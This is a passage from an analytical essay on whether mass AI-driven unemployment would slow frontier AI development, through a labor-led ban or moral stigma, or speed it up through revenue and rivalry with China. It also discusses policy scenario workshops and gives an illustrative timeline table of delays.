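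Workers in many countries would then have to turn against frontier AI together. Sterri and Skjelbred expect unions to lead them, joined by small and medium-sized businesses that AI threatens to ruin. They think labor movements can coordinate across borders better than AI safety organizations, which consist of a small elite. Workers in countries that adopt AI late might join because they can see what is coming.

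Earlier job losses give little support for this hope. Robots weakened unions in Western Europe and moved voters toward nationalist parties, and American dockworkers won protection only for their own ports. Chinese workers who wanted a ban would also have no independent union to demand it, because China's only legal trade unions belong to a federation that the Communist Party controls.

The movement would also have to demand a ban on research, not just limits on use. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that workers should care about the difference because, if governments banned only the use of AI, investors could keep funding better models while they waited, and the temptation to use those models would grow until the ban collapsed. This is a reasonable argument, but to act on it, a displaced accountant would have to worry about models that don't exist yet. The workplace AI rules that voters and unions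 have sought so far concern the models and machines that employers already have.

Each of these conditions depends on the ones before it. If fast job loss, an international movement and an enforceable ban each had a 50 percent chance once the previous condition was met, the chance of a ban would be one in eight. But a movement that failed to win a global ban might still win a national cap on training or stop some data centers. So Sterri and Skjelbred could be right that job loss would slow development even if they are wrong about the ban.

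### Too late, or too dangerous?

Critics could object that AI will become dangerous long before employers have adopted it widely enough to cause a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that the most capable models cost so much that investors will insist on a business case, so developers will have to launch products and automate jobs along the way.

This reply is only partly convincing. Investors already cover part of the largest technology companies' AI spending because they expect returns years from now. AI companies can also grow by selling tools that help programmers without replacing them. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Sterri and Skjelbred's own warning about limits on use. If investors would keep funding research while a ban kept AI out of workplaces, they don't need to see mass automation before they pay for dangerous models.

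Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power, and these might be less willing to cooperate on a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred take this risk seriously, and add that unemployed people with advanced skills might be more willing to misuse AI and that unstable countries might be more likely to go to war. But they think slowing automation would be worse, because it is hard to unite people against a threat they don't yet feel, and because far more capable systems would enter the economy all at once if a ban on AI at work later collapsed.

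Even if they are right about the alternative, that does not make authoritarian rule less likely. The European evidence suggests that their plan could backfire, since the radical-right parties that gained votes because of robots mostly promote AI in parliament. An authoritarian government could easily ban training at home, but other countries would have little reason to trust it to keep an agreement that depended on inspections.

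Sterri and Skjelbred's plan needs a sudden shock, so they suggest that opponents of advanced AI might at first support faster automation and even oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labor protections, taxes on AI use or a basic income. They admit that this is ethically dubious. It would also be hard to organize, because workers would not trust a movement that had helped to automate their jobs. One group would have to speed up automation while another rallied the displaced workers. If no revolt followed, the plan would only have sped up AI development.

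### Moral stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested in 2023 that public anger could slow AI without a ban. He expected people who lost their jobs to AI, or were outraged by it for other reasons, to start treating AI research as evil. He thought lawyers, accountants and engineers would be especially effective opponents because they are educated and politically engaged, and would have time to organize once unemployed. Many would also be angry on behalf of their children.

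Miller thought the stigma would push researchers into fields that didn't embarrass their families. Investors would avoid AI as many now avoid tobacco, and suppliers from cloud companies to law firms would turn AI developers away. Laws might follow, since governments find it easier to ban what the public already condemns. He thought AI researchers were unusually vulnerable to stigma because they are used to admiration and can easily find other well-paid work.

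Unlike most reactions to job loss, this one would affect frontier development directly, and it would need no majority in Congress.

There is little sign so far of the backlash Miller described. Communities that refuse to host data centers come closest, but they mostly object to higher electricity bills and water use. Tobacco companies have survived decades of disapproval because their product stayed profitable. A stigma confined to the United States might also move researchers abroad, or drive out the most scrupulous and leave the work to people who care less about the dangers. But in 2023 Miller expected unemployment to provoke the backlash within 5 to 20 years, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

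### The case for acceleration

Mass job loss could also speed up AI development, and that wouldn't take a political movement. Suppose employers replace five million workers with AI within two years. Part of the saved wages goes to AI companies, and the layoffs convince investors that AI can do paid work, so they put more money into the next model. Firms that have kept their staff see competitors cutting costs and start to automate too. Governments hear that Chinese companies will take business from any country that holds back. They also need money for benefits, so they welcome whatever promises growth. Each group only has to do what already seems to be in its interest, and much of this can happen before a legislature finishes its hearings.

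No single source makes this case as fully as Sterri and Skjelbred make theirs, but parts of it have defenders. *Preparing for AI labour shocks should be a resilience priority for Europe*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, comes closest to the argument from revenue. It describes a cycle in which better AI attracts customers, their demand justifies new data centers, and these make AI cheaper and speed up its development. The think tank uses the cycle to urge Europe to prepare for job losses, not to predict how the losses would affect research. President Trump makes the argument from rivalry with China.

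The argument from fiscal need has no obvious advocate, though the White House does count on growth to improve the budget. The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists about one policy that a government in need of revenue might choose, a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure. That is about a seventh of what the five largest builders planned to invest in 2026. The economists expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, the same as a program to retrain workers. By their estimates, a government that wanted growth could therefore get as much from retraining. Almost 72 percent of the economists supported retraining, but they gave it only a 10 percent chance of becoming policy.

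The arguments from revenue and fiscal need are also hard to combine. AI companies gain most from job loss in a boom, when employers can afford new software and investors are confident, but the government may not be short of money then. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, in which labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent but the economy is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.6, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI. Wages are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs and 34 percent higher in other jobs. The government would have to support many unemployed office workers, but it would collect about as much tax on wages as it would without AI, and more on profits.

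In a slump, the government would urgently want growth, but AI companies might not be able to provide it. Georgieva writes that the largest data center companies accounted for less than 1 percent of new investment-grade corporate bonds two years ago and now account for 10 percent. Many of these companies invest in AI developers that then rent their data centers, so disappointing revenue at one company could hurt the others. A government can't quickly replace hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment.

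Rivalry with China would push the American government toward faster AI development whether unemployment was high or low. The rivalry already exists with unemployment at 4 percent, so only an increase in it during mass unemployment could count as an effect of job loss.

### How scenario exercises treat public resistance

Most scenario exercises on AI's economic effects assume that frontier AI will keep advancing. At the IMF workshop, about 50 economists and AI experts discussed two five-year scenarios. In both, AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In the "baseline" scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow its adoption. In the "runaway" scenario, firms adopt it quickly and many people lose their jobs.

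In the baseline scenario, resistance takes the form of licensing rules, unions and political protection, which keep many older workers in their jobs. Younger people struggle to find work, and some give up. The organizers assumed that developers would improve their models as fast as in the runaway scenario. But slower adoption would leave AI companies with less revenue for research, so frontier progress should probably differ between the two scenarios as well. Resistance also slows adoption in the scenario by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek in which public skepticism keeps job losses manageable. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out politics.

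The nonprofit Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 people planned for a "Slow" and a "Fast" future. About a third worked in industry, including AI labs, and most of the rest came from unions and civil society. Proposals that drew support in the American discussions included taxes on AI wealth, more collective bargaining, better unemployment insurance and more job training. None of these would limit the development of new models, though many participants worried they wouldn't be enough for the Fast future.

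In the workshop's global discussions, participants objected most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use so that governments could review their effects. They preferred to deal with risks before release, through design and regulation. Such rules would apply to developers as well as employers, so they could slow frontier development more than a pause on existing agents would.

*Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), a report by the research organization RAND, draws on 26 games from a series called "Day After Artificial General Intelligence". The games are about a period when economic stability, public trust in institutions and control over AI might all collapse. Players face job loss that very advanced AI has already caused, so it comes too late to delay that AI.

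### An illustrative timeline

A simple calculation shows how much the order of events matters. Suppose mass job loss begins today, and transformative AI would otherwise arrive in two, five or ten years. For the first twelve months, the pace of frontier development doesn't change. Then the wages employers save start to reach AI companies, and development runs 10 percent faster than it would have without the job loss. Later, a law restricting AI training takes effect, and development runs 20 percent slower than that same baseline.

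The four past automation shocks that led to national legislation give some idea of how long the law might take. The delay ranged from 12 to 44 months, with a median of about 23. Writing and enforcing the rules might take another six months, so the law would take effect after 18 months with the shortest delay, about 29 with the median and 50 with the longest. The table shows how much earlier or later transformative AI would arrive than in a world without job loss.

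| Law takes effect | Transformative AI two years away | Five years away | Ten years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 18 months | 1 month later | 10 months later | 25 months later |
| After 29 months | 1 month earlier | 6 months later | 21 months later |
| After 50 months | 1 month earlier | 2 months earlier | 13 months later |
| Never | 1 month earlier | 4 months earlier | 10 months earlier |

With the median delay, the two effects cancel out if transformative AI is a little over three years away when the job losses begin. Job loss speeds up its arrival slightly if it is closer than that and delays it if it is further away. For example, if the job losses began in early 2028 and transformative AI was due in early 2032, it would arrive less than three months late.

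The percentages are guesses. A 10 percent speedup is probably too high, because the $100 billion a year in the earlier example is only about 12 percent of the largest builders' 2026 spending plans, and the share would be smaller if running costs were included. If frightened lenders slowed development by 10 percent instead, transformative AI that was five years away would arrive about five months late, even if no law passed. The 18-month row should also get less weight than the others, because the only law that passed that quickly protected machines.

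Sterri and Skjelbred's ban would have a much larger effect than a 20 percent slowdown. If every country obeyed it, it would delay transformative AI for as long as it lasted. But if it took 29 months to take effect, it would be too late to delay AI that was two years away. A moratorium on data centers would take even longer to affect training. Even if lawmakers passed one within a year of the first mass layoffs, it would mostly start to matter in the fourth year because of construction times.

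Governments could react faster if they agreed on a response in advance. At the Partnership on AI workshop, some groups proposed triggers that would automatically start a response, such as expanded unemployment insurance, once job losses reached a certain level. Others replied that governments have built such policies only after a crisis forced them to. If the triggers worked, workers would receive money long before Congress could pass a law on training AI models, which might reduce demand for that law.
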